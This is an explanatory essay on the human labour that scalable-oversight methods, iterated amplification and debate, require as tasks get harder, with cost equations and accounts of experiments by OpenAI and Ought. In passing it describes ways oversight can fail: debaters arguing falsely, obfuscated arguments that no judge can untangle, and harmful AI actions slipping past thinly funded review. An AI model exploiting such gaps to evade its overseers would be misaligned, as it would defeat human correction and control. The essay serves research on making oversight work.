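# How much human labour amplification and debate need as tasks get harder

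## What amplification and debate ask of people, and how to count it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI work that people could not evaluate unaided, or could not afford to evaluate. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods for it. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of several copies of that same model, and repeats this as the model improves. Debate trains two AI debaters to argue about an answer while a judge decides who wins. Both methods take human working time, and whether a developer can afford them depends on how that time grows as tasks get harder.

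Amplification and debate are both variations on the ordinary way of training a model from human feedback. The model produces one or two answers to a question, and a person provides a label by rating the answer or picking the better of the two. The developer uses many labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the person would prefer, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. This depends on the person being able to tell a good answer from a bad one in the time available. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes human labelling as the current practice and warns that oversight run mainly by people does not scale.

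A short reply to an everyday question takes a minute or so to judge, but a piece of professional work takes much longer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval*, a test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, that experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess one AI-made deliverable. Doing the task themselves would have taken 404 minutes. At 109 minutes each, 10,000 labels would take about 18,000 hours, or nine years of one person's full-time work.

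Longer outputs take even more time to review. An AI-written analysis might have 4,096 steps, where a step could be a calculation, a figure copied from a source or an inference from earlier steps. If a person needs two minutes to check each step, direct review takes 8,192 minutes, or about 137 hours. That is nearly three and a half working weeks for one training example, and a thousand such examples would take one reviewer 68 years.

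When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, people review a smaller share of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose engineers took up AI coding tools. The volume of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Engineers did not have to undo changes more often afterwards, but that is a coarse measure of quality and misses many defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research code, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median difference of 8.1 percentage points. Code review is a different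 job from labelling training data, but it draws on the same limited supply of expert attention.

### One round of amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from the observation that a person with helpers can answer harder questions than a person alone. One of their illustrations is a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. A round of training on that question would go like this:

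1. The person reads the question and writes a subquestion that would help with it, for instance which design costs less in total.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion.
3. The person reads that answer and writes the next subquestion, perhaps about which groups of passengers each design serves badly. This goes on for a fixed number of subquestions.
4. The person weighs the subanswers and writes a final answer.
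5. The training procedure adjusts the model so that it gives this final answer directly, without the subquestions. This step is distillation.

The person chooses the subquestions and combines the subanswers, which takes *k* + 1 decisions for *k* subquestions. Copies of the model answer the subquestions, and distillation needs no human labour. The person is still needed because no outside measure of a good transit system exists. How much a longer commute for one district should count against a lower budget is a value judgment, and the model can learn it only from how people combine the subanswers.

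At first the copies answer at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model learns to imitate the simple answers that people can give unaided. In the next round its copies can supply those answers, so the person can handle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers too.

After enough rounds, this builds up the equivalent of a large decomposition tree. A question is split into *w* subquestions, each of those is split again, and so on for *d* levels, ending in *w*^*d* questions that a person can answer directly. The 4,096-step analysis fits a tree of width 2 and depth 12, or of width 8 and depth 4. The person handles one split at a time and the copies answer the subquestions using what they learned in earlier rounds, so nobody works through the whole tree.

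Even so, having a person handle every split of every training question would take a lot of human labour. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a human predictor, a model that imitates the person's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers. The predictor produces most of the training data. People still supply new decisions throughout training, because the copies' subanswers change as the model learns and the predictor must be updated to match. In their experiment, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the person, so the results are evidence about how many decisions are needed, but not about how long a person would take to make them.

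### One debate

The basic game of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, has fewer places for a person:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The training procedure rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

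If the judge is a person, the only human work is reaching a verdict, while the debaters search for evidence and flaws. In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle a small question about passports instead of comparing every possible destination. Each debater had every reason to raise the most damaging point available, so the line of argument they followed stands in for all the ones they didn't.

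That inference needs the premise that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues state this premise openly and treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

In cross-examination, a stricter version of the game, one debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a single step for the judge to check. For the 4,096-step analysis, a person would spend two minutes checking one step instead of 137 hours checking them all, provided the opponent can find the bad step if there is one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for idealised debaters.

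People do not need to judge every debate either. Irving and colleagues propose training a judge model on people's verdicts and having it decide most debates. A developer can check how far the model differs from human judges by showing the same debate to the model and a person. Irving and colleagues expect the judge model to need less training data than the debaters, because they assume that judging a debate is easier than conducting one.

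### Too expensive to check, or impossible to check

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, thinks the main use of scalable oversight is to get better oversight per human hour. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) asks the reader to imagine AI systems that take a great many actions. People could eventually understand any one of these actions, but they don't have time to study each one for long enough. Shlegeris thinks this use is left out when people introduce scalable oversight, as they often do, by describing an AI so capable that its actions have properties no human could grasp.

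Shlegeris's main reason is that a developer who has to oversee many actions can spend only a tiny fraction of the project's budget on human labour for each one. He also expects much of the danger to come from early transformative systems that are not far above human ability. He finds it implausible that a harmful action by such a system would get past a review that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that one would get past the review it actually receives. With the 137-hour analysis, for example, a developer could pay for direct review once, as a test, but not in every training episode.

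The cheapest plan might therefore use few labels and spend a lot on each, if larger models learn more from every label, which Shlegeris raises as an open question. Researchers designing these methods should also often imagine that they can produce a couple of labels by hand, slowly and at some expense. He concedes that for arbitrarily subtle actions, an expensive review is no different from an impossible one, because nobody will carry out a review that costs more than the entire project.

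The older papers put more weight on what people cannot do. Christiano and colleagues call some tasks "beyond human scale", among them setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. They say a single person can neither do such work nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for the results is possible in principle, but for a transit system that might take ten years. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) likewise defines the problem as overseeing systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* claims that even all the available human labour will not be enough for robust alignment.

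A recent case has elements of both. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time, while experts typically take months or years to review a major result. This gap between production and review is exactly Shlegeris's problem. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports a mathematician's complaint that even experts cannot follow some of the papers. This is weaker evidence for uncheckable work than it sounds, because someone may still be able to check a badly written proof by rewriting it, and OpenAI had put some of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

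Shlegeris's framing is the more useful one for estimating labour, but counting hours makes sense only if the method ends in narrow questions that some person can answer. Obfuscated arguments don't meet this condition. These are false arguments split up so that both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it with reasonable effort. No narrow question then reaches the judge, and more judging time would not help. A reply to Shlegeris's post cites obfuscated arguments as a case where the problem stops being purely quantitative. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce training labels, includes both worries in its problem statement, that human supervision may be scarce and that it may be less capable than the system it supervises.

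### The cost equation

The unit for counting labour is the judgment, meaning one human decision on one narrow question. In amplification a judgment may be the choice of a subquestion. In a debate it may be a ruling on a disputed step. Total human hours are then

H = F + N × f × j × r × t

| Symbol | Meaning | Direct review of 1,000 analyses |
|---|---|---|
| H | total human hours | about 136,500 |
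| F | fixed hours, whatever the amount of training | set to 0 for simplicity |
| N | training episodes, each one an attempt by the model that receives a label | 1,000 |
| f | share of episodes that people label | 1 |
| j | judgments per labelled episode | 4,096 |
| r | repeats: how many times people make each judgment | 1 |
| t | hours per judgment | 1/30 (two minutes) |

F includes writing instructions, preparing test questions and qualifying the judges. The experts in GDPval, for instance, had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training and a quiz before they took part. A developer may also want repeat judgments because people disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues found that pairs of expert graders agreed 71% of the time.

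A human predictor or a judge model lowers f, since it takes over episodes that people would otherwise label. Amplification and debate themselves aim to lower j. Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the variable labour tenfold if the others stay the same, but often they don't. Reading an entire debate takes longer than checking one line of arithmetic, and replacing 4,096 short checks with a single judgment saves no time if that judgment takes 137 hours.

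If the questions that need the most judgments are also the slowest to judge, averaging the number of judgments and the time per judgment separately across episodes, then multiplying the two, gives too low an estimate. Suppose half the labelled episodes need 2 judgments of 0.1 hours each and the other half need 10 judgments of 0.5 hours each. The true mean is 2.6 hours per episode, but multiplying the separate averages, 6 judgments and 0.3 hours, gives 1.8 hours.

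### Three meanings of "harder"

A task can be harder because it has more steps, because its steps depend on one another more deeply, or because each step takes more expertise to check. Each of these changes different terms in the equation.

Extra steps affect j. If the analysis grows from 4,096 steps to 8,192, direct review doubles from 137 hours to 273. Under cross-examination, the person still checks one step, which the opponent picks from a longer list. Amplification with a tree of width 2 needs one more level. The person makes no more decisions at each split, but the model must learn another layer of questions, which may require more training episodes and so raise N.

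Deeper dependence between steps is easy to overlook because it hardly changes how long direct review takes. Suppose one analysis adds up 4,096 separate invoices and another has 4,096 steps that each use the previous step's result. Both take 137 hours to review if the reviewer assumes the inputs to each step are correct. Adding the invoices in pairs reaches the total in 12 levels, while the chain is 4,096 levels deep. A debate that starts at the conclusion and works down one level at a time gets longer with every level, so j rises if a person has to rule at each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give separate limits on the judge's work, one set by the depth of a computation and one by its size. Depth can also raise r, because an error at step 5 of the chain can spoil the 4,091 steps that follow, whereas a wrong invoice shifts the total a little. A developer therefore has more reason to pay for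 a second opinion on step 5.

Needing expertise raises t. If a step takes a specialist twenty minutes to check instead of taking a layperson two, direct review of the analysis goes from 137 hours to 1,365. Specialist hours also cost more, which H does not include, and fewer people can supply them. The GDPval reviews needed graders from the relevant occupation and cost $86 each at median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues think is probably too low for people with that experience. Decomposition can sometimes get around the shortage by splitting one twenty-minute specialist check into ten two-minute checks that any careful person could do. Then t falls, j rises by the same factor and the total hours stay the same, but many more people can do the work.

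## Human decisions per question under amplification

Amplification saves labour through distillation. Without it, people have to do the work at every node of the decomposition tree. For the 4,096-step analysis, a tree of width 4 and depth 6 has 4,096 nodes at the bottom, where someone checks a single step, and 1,365 nodes above them, where someone splits a question into four and later combines the answers. At two minutes per node, the 5,461 nodes take about 182 hours, compared with 137 hours for direct review.

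Two minutes per node is also generous, because a person who asks four subquestions and then answers makes five decisions. If each decision takes two minutes, the same tree takes 364 hours. Other shapes do no better than direct review either:

| Tree | Splits | Nodes in all | Hours at two minutes per node | Hours at two minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| width 2, depth 12 | 4,095 | 8,191 | 273 | 546 |
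| width 4, depth 6 | 1,365 | 5,461 | 182 | 364 |
| width 8, depth 4 | 585 | 4,681 | 156 | 312 |

A fully staffed tree takes at least 137 hours, since every step still gets its own check. Its only advantage is that nobody has to understand the whole analysis at once, which makes each person's task easier but doesn't reduce the total hours. The hours also rise quickly with depth, and one more level at width 4 brings the tree to 21,845 nodes and 728 hours. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) notes that the work in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which makes it infeasible to build the tree for a large problem.

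### Why a transcript covers only one level

Christiano and colleagues avoid building the tree by running four processes at the same time:

1. A person answers a training question with the help of *k* subquestions, and the system stores a transcript of the question, the subquestions, the subanswers and the final answer.
2. The human predictor trains on these transcripts.
3. The predictor takes the person's place on many more questions, while the model again answers the subquestions. The system keeps only the original question and the final answer.
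4. The model trains on these pairs, which is the distillation step.

People work only in the first process. Suppose the training question comes from two levels below the top of the tree, so that its answer depends on 256 of the 4,096 steps. The person asks four subquestions, each depending on 64 steps. The model answers each one directly, because it learned to handle questions of that size in earlier rounds. The person then combines the answers. This takes five decisions, or ten minutes. Having people work at all 341 nodes needed to answer the same question would take more than eleven hours.

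So the size of the tree has no effect on the cost of one transcript. The total depends on how many transcripts the predictor needs before it can split and combine questions by itself, and that depends on how many different kinds of split there are to learn. If there are *m* kinds and each takes *n* transcripts, then

human hours = m × n × (k + 1) × t

In the cost equation, m × n is the number of episodes people label (N × f), and k + 1 is the number of judgments per episode (j).

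Suppose each kind of split takes 10,000 decisions to learn, about as many as one of the toy tasks in the 2018 experiment needed. If a single kind of split works at every level of the analysis, people spend 333 hours, however many analyses the developer trains on. If each of the six levels needs its own kind, they spend 2,000 hours. If all 1,365 splits differ, they spend 455,000 hours, over three times what direct review of a thousand analyses would take. The two methods take equal time at about 410 kinds of split. These figures exclude the bottom-level checks, which people must also do until the model can.

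Realistic tasks probably fall somewhere between these cases. In the transit example from Christiano and colleagues, some parts of the decomposition recur, such as looking for comparable projects, which the person does when estimating construction costs and again for maintenance costs. Other parts have little in common. For example, estimating how long passengers wait doesn't prepare the person to decide how to trade immediate costs against distant ones.

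### Five toy tasks and a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with problem sizes from 8 to 64. Training started at size 8, and the size went up each time the model reached 85% accuracy in predicting its training answers. The paper calls the program that stood in for the person the decomposition oracle, and reports how often training consulted it:

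| Task | What the model had to find | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | where an element ends up after many rounds of the same reshuffling | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | the label that a group of connected points shares | 20,000 |
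| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

The source of the saving is clearest in wildcard search. A pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* stands for every six-digit binary number with those two digits in those places. The program requests the sum with the first star replaced by 0, then the sum with it replaced by 1, and adds the two results. The same rule applies however many stars are left.

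A pattern of six stars has a tree with 63 splits, and each split takes three decisions, for a total of 189. If one oracle call is one decision, which is consistent with the paper's count of 3 to 10 calls per question, then 10,000 calls would cover about 53 complete trees. With distillation, the same number of calls was enough to train a model for the whole task.

Ordinary supervised learning on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples for these tasks, at least 400 times the largest number of oracle calls. The amplified model also trained on a very large number of answers, but the predictor generated them. Amplification therefore replaced some of the labelling with computation. It took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because producing each target answer meant running the model and the predictor several times.

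The two tasks with the most oracle calls, union find and shortest path, are also the two whose decompositions the paper describes as somewhat more complex. For shortest path, the program asks for the first point on the route, checks that this point is next to the start, asks for the remaining distance, and returns a question mark if the check fails. Five tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is what one would expect if labour increases with the variety of splits. Each total combines all problem sizes, so the totals don't show how the number of calls grows as the tree gets deeper.

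The program's task was also easier than a person's would be, because whenever it needed a basic fact, such as the value of the function for one input, it immediately received the correct value. In the 4,096-step analysis, those basic facts are the 4,096 checks.

Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks will need much more data, since predicting the person's decisions might require a high-quality language model. They also say the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, which only trials with people can settle. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei said the methods had been explored only "in a preliminary way" and expected later versions to include feedback from actual humans.

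One part of the warning applies somewhat less now than it did in 2018, because a developer can start the predictor from a language model that already writes sensible subquestions. People would mainly have to teach it the choices specific to the task. The assumption that hard questions can be broken into manageable ones still matters as much as it did then. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on breaking any question that is too hard to supervise directly into questions that its writers "hypothesize can be supervised".

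Christiano and colleagues expect the saving in human labour to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question is easier than answering it without help. This is plausible for any single split, but the total labour also depends on how many kinds of split there are, and there could be a great many even if each is easy for a person.

### Keeping the predictor current and covering every subquestion

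The predictor needs new transcripts throughout training because the model's subanswers keep changing. Early transcripts mostly show how a person handles useless subanswers, so the predictor learns little from them about when a person would distrust a plausible one.

This means that greater depth requires more human labour even when the same kind of split works at every level. The model learns the lowest level first and works upwards, and at each new level its subanswers go from useless to useful again. If each level takes 500 new transcripts, people spend 83 hours per level at width 4, and 500 hours on all six levels. Labour still grows slowly with length. An analysis four times as long, with 16,384 steps, has one more level, which adds 83 hours of transcripts in total, whereas direct review would take another 410 hours for each analysis.

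The training questions also have to include all the subquestions that come from breaking larger questions down, or the model will never learn to answer them. In the experiment, Christiano and colleagues chose the question distributions so that each subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing. For permutation powering, they first picked the rough size of the exponent at random, so that small and large exponents appeared about equally often. On a realistic task, the developer starts with the questions that people care about and has to construct the rest of the distribution.

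Sampling splits at random can waste a lot of labour. Of the 1,365 splits in the width-4 tree, 1,024 are just above the individual steps and only one is at the top. A developer who samples at random would need about 136,500 transcripts, or 22,750 hours of work, to collect 100 from the top level. Sampling equally from all six levels would collect the same 100 with 600 transcripts, or 100 hours of work.

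Tests on whole questions can reveal some gaps in coverage. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) considers tasks in which a wrong first step always ruins the result. A model therefore gets the first step wrong no more often than the whole task, so high accuracy on whole analyses is evidence that the model makes the first split well. This guarantee weakens for questions unlike the ones that begin the tested tasks, by a factor that depends on how well the test covers them. Good results on separate splits don't guarantee good results on the whole analysis, because errors accumulate.

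### How errors multiply across levels

Suppose the model answers each subquestion correctly with probability *a*, the errors are independent, and the final answer is right only if all *k* subanswers are. The final answer is then right with probability *a*^*k*. With four subanswers, 99% accuracy on each gives 96% accuracy on the final answer, 95% gives 81%, and 90% gives 66%.

The loss repeats at the next level, because the model trains on these answers and then uses them as subanswers. If it gets 99% of individual steps right, it is 96% accurate one level up, 85% after two levels, 53% after three and 8% after four. It would almost never be right at the top of the six-level tree, because all 4,096 steps would have to be correct.

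Christiano and colleagues observed a milder form of this. The predictor and the model working together at one depth were slightly less accurate than the model alone at the depth below. The model in turn was always less accurate than the combined system it was learning to imitate. So each level loses accuracy once in combining the subanswers and once in distillation. For small error rates the losses roughly add up. If the error rate on individual steps is e₀ and distillation adds an error η at each level, the error at the top is at most about

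w^d × e₀ + (w^d − 1)/(w − 1) × η

which for the running example is 4,096 × e₀ + 1,365 × η. If the two rates are equal, each has to be below about 1 in 54,600 to keep the error at the top under 10%. The size of the tree no longer affects the cost of a transcript, but it does affect how accurate everything that the models learn from those transcripts has to be.

The formula *a*^*k* can underestimate the chance that every subanswer is correct, because if the average error rate stays the same, errors that cluster make a fully correct run more likely. Four copies that are each right 95% of the time and always fail together give a correct set of subanswers 95% of the time, compared with 81% if their errors were independent. Copies of a single model may well make the same mistakes. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same formula for chains of steps and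 treats it as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that correlated errors can only make success less likely, but this isn't true in general.

Measured accuracy can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In *CodeWalk* (2026), models calculated the running time of programs made of successive stages, where a mistake about one stage could spoil every later one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten, whereas raising 68.8% to the tenth power gives about 2%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, almost entirely because it ran out of time.

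*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models made more errors on tasks presented together than their error rates on each task alone would predict, because they spent fewer reasoning tokens on each. This supports giving each subquestion to its own copy of the model, as amplification does, and measuring accuracy at each level of the tree instead of extrapolating from single questions.

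The formula also leaves out whoever splits the question and merges the subanswers. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) separately measures mistakes in decomposing, solving and merging. With four subanswers that are each 99% reliable, one level is right 96% of the time. If splitting and merging are also each 99% reliable, that falls to 94%. But whoever merges the subanswers can sometimes recover from a wrong one, if they can work out the question afresh and treat the subanswers as hints. For example, a person who sees that one region's revenue exceeds the company's total knows something is wrong and can ask again.

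Separate copies also limit how far a mistake spreads, although a subtask's wrong answer still gets passed on. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a subtask returns only its answer, faulty reasoning inside it can't carry over into neighbouring subtasks.

### Buying accuracy with computing

Computation can replace some of the human labour otherwise needed for this accuracy. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a process of *L* steps fails with probability at most δ if the error at each step is at most δ/*L*, even when the errors depend on one another. For 4,096 steps and a 10% chance of failure, this allows an error rate of about 1 in 41,000 at each step. Repeatedly criticising and comparing candidate steps reduces the selection error exponentially, so the number of repeats has to grow only with the logarithm of the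 number of steps. This works if a correct candidate is among the proposals and the comparisons are at least slightly better than chance.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), such a system solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It generated several samples of each move and chose among them by vote. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, though a few moves needed many more. The puzzle is a favourable case because one simple rule governs every move.

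Voting helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the predictor has learned a wrong way to combine subanswers, it will make the same mistake on every attempt, and the majority answer will be wrong. Distillation probably has the same limitation. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a small rerun of the 2018 code with deliberate failures in the decomposition, found that the trained model became more reliable than the amplified system that supervised it. Random failures can average out over many training examples, but the model learns consistent failures as part of the task. The rerun used a tiny model and easy tasks, so it is weak evidence about how much noise distillation removes at scale. People still need to correct the predictor's consistent errors with new transcripts that show the right decision.

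Adding levels of supervision also has diminishing returns in a related setting. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a stack of AI overseers in which each level supervises a stronger one. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time for a system 400 Elo points above the baseline overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about ten points for every point the weaker player scores. The paper also found an optimal number of levels. Its figures don't apply to a decomposition tree, because its levels are successive overseers, not layers of subquestions.

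### Does a longer chain need more examples?

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that applies one rule *T* times in a row to reach an answer. If every training example shows all the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of *T*, which seems encouraging for deep trees. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) improves on this result, proving that for rules of limited complexity the number need not depend on *T*. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow as fast as *T*.

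The result depends on using the same rule at every step. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step has its own rule, growth in proportion to *T* is unavoidable. This matches the count of *m* kinds of split. Six levels that share a rule take about as much human labour to teach as one level, while six levels with different rules take about six times as much.

In these theorems, however, each example is a complete chain, and a person who spends two minutes on each step needs about 137 hours to write out a chain of 4,096 steps. If the chain doubles in length and the number of examples stays fixed, the human work doubles. Examples with only final answers are worse, since the developer may need more of them and a person must solve the whole problem to produce each one.

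One-level transcripts avoid the long examples, but they need more accurate decisions. Under the simplest learning bounds, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the error the developer can accept. Adding a level at width 4 cuts the acceptable error per split to about a quarter, so it could require about four times as many transcripts, and labour would then grow with the size of the tree.

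These are worst-case guarantees for noise-free labels, and the number of labels needed in practice may be far lower. If the predictor can learn a rule exactly, its error falls to zero and it doesn't need to be more accurate as depth increases. This may be part of why the toy tasks needed so few labels, since a short program made every decomposition decision. A person's judgment about how to weigh four conflicting revenue estimates is much harder to predict exactly, so the extra accuracy could require many more labels.

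Sometimes more transcripts won't help, because the model can't do the work of a large tree in a single answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that can't learn to multiply large integers in one step, even when it trains on correct products. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) found a similar limit on nested true-or-false problems. At a depth of 12, a model that answered in one go scored 51.8%, about what guessing would give, while a method that worked step by step scored 66.7%. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer can handle larger trees, but a large enough tree will exceed their capacity too.

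Imperfect distillation can still be useful. Evans and colleagues compare it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose neural network compresses an enormous tree of possible moves. The network plays imperfectly on its own and better when the program also searches ahead. They suggest that amplification could similarly use the model's direct answer when its confidence is high and known to be reliable, and otherwise split the question again. In the width-4 tree, each extra split requires four more model answers and five more decisions by the predictor. It requires another ten minutes of a person's time only if the predictor's confidence is also low.

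## Decomposition tried with real people

No people took part in the 2018 experiment. Three years later, OpenAI timed paid labellers as they worked on tasks in a decomposition tree. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise whole novels.

### A novel as a tree of passages

The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). A fixed program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, the program joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This produced about 20 second-level summaries, and usually two more levels followed, ending in one summary of the book. For each summary, the model also received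 as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that the new one followed on from them.

Because the program did the splitting, the trial is evidence about how much labour it takes to answer at a node, but not about how much it takes to choose subquestions. Labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate (demonstrations) and read pairs of the model's summaries to pick the better one (comparisons). The project collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in total.

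| Human task | Reading | Writing or choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on one passage | 2.5 min | 4 min | 6.5 min |
| Comparison on one passage | 2.5 min | 1.5 min | 4 min |
| Comparison, when labellers make three per passage | 0.8 min | 1.5 min | 2.3 min |
| Summary of a whole book without the tree | over 12 hours | over 1 hour | over 13 hours |

In practice, comparisons made three at a time were even quicker, at 1.8 minutes each. For the tree in general, Wu and colleagues give 10 to 15 minutes for a demonstration and the same for a set of three comparisons. A label near the root therefore took perhaps twice as long as one at the bottom. Without the tree, summarizing the whole book would have taken 120 times as long as summarizing one passage.

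At 1.8 minutes each, 100,000 labels would take 3,000 hours, and at 15 minutes each they would take 25,000. The true total is between the two and depends on the mix of labels. Wu and colleagues estimate that the same working time would have produced at most 2,000 book summaries written by people who had read the books.

The model saved labour by writing the summaries below the one a labeller was working on. People would have needed 26 to 28 hours to write all 224 or so summaries in one book's tree, about twice as long as reading the book and summarising it directly. Wu and colleagues call writing the whole tree by hand prohibitively expensive.

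Testing the finished system still required people to read whole books. For each of 40 popular books published in 2020, two labellers read the book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries. At 13 hours per reader per book, this took over 1,000 hours. Those hours belong in the fixed term F of the cost equation, because a project with fewer labels would have needed just as much reading to run the same test.

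### Why labelling began at the bottom

Labellers first worked only on the opening passages of each book, the 10 to 13 that feed into the first node on the second level. Once the model summarised those passages reasonably well, the labellers started on that node too, and later on the rest of the tree. The researchers used their judgement to decide when to move on, without a fixed threshold.

This order avoids wasting labour. A labeller near the root reads summaries that the model wrote lower down, and if those are poor, there is little to learn from labelling a summary of them. Wu and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another less often when the input summaries were less coherent, so labels collected too early are also noisier. Each round of training changes the summaries too, and the inputs higher up then no longer match the ones the model trained on. Further training on the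 passages tended to improve the summaries one level up.

Models trained on labels from only the two lowest levels, using just the first second-level node and its passages, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The task at every node is to write a shorter version of some text, so there is essentially one kind of task to learn. When that is true, people don't have to supply new labels for each extra level, which is less work than the 500 transcripts per level assumed earlier in the 4,096-step analysis.

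I would be a poor bet, though, to expect this of analyses whose levels differ, and the comparison itself has a flaw.

Training on the full tree went badly, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. The last of their large models did worse at every level than the one before, and they could not rule out a bug. One possible cause was that they chose training nodes by picking a level at random, then a node on that level. This saves labour at the top of a tree, but it meant that only about a third of training episodes were on passages, which make up nine tenths of the nodes. Their best full-tree model did somewhat worse at the lower levels than the model trained on only the two lowest levels.

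Labellers rated whole-book summaries significantly lower than summaries at any individual node. Over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but their average rating was well below that of human summaries.

The labels at the nodes could not show this decline, because labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. If a lower-level summary wrongly reported a character's death, a higher-level summary that repeated it would count as accurate, and only someone who had read the book could catch the mistake.

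### People at every node

Ought, a research non-profit, tried a more demanding version in which people did the work at every node. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem through small contributions from people who each see only a little of the problem.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including strategy discussions. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and had 90 seconds for each node.

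According to Ought (2018), questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or 6 to 24 times as long. The increase in human hours is larger still if several people were working on a question at once. Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limits on how many characters a participant could read and write. To save time, it let some participants see the full text and answer the less interesting subquestions directly.

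A second trial, which Shlegeris had suggested, replaced the tree with a relay of programmers (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each player spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, then passed notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four of them.

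Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem working alone. At that rate, one person could have solved all 40 in 13 to 60 hours. The comparison is rough because the volunteers varied in skill, some could not have solved the problems alone, and many chains stopped after a few players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient, and think practice might help.

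Players sometimes had trouble picking up work from the notes others left. One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten-minute turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. It failed, probably because one line of code contained an error that nobody found in a ten-minute turn.

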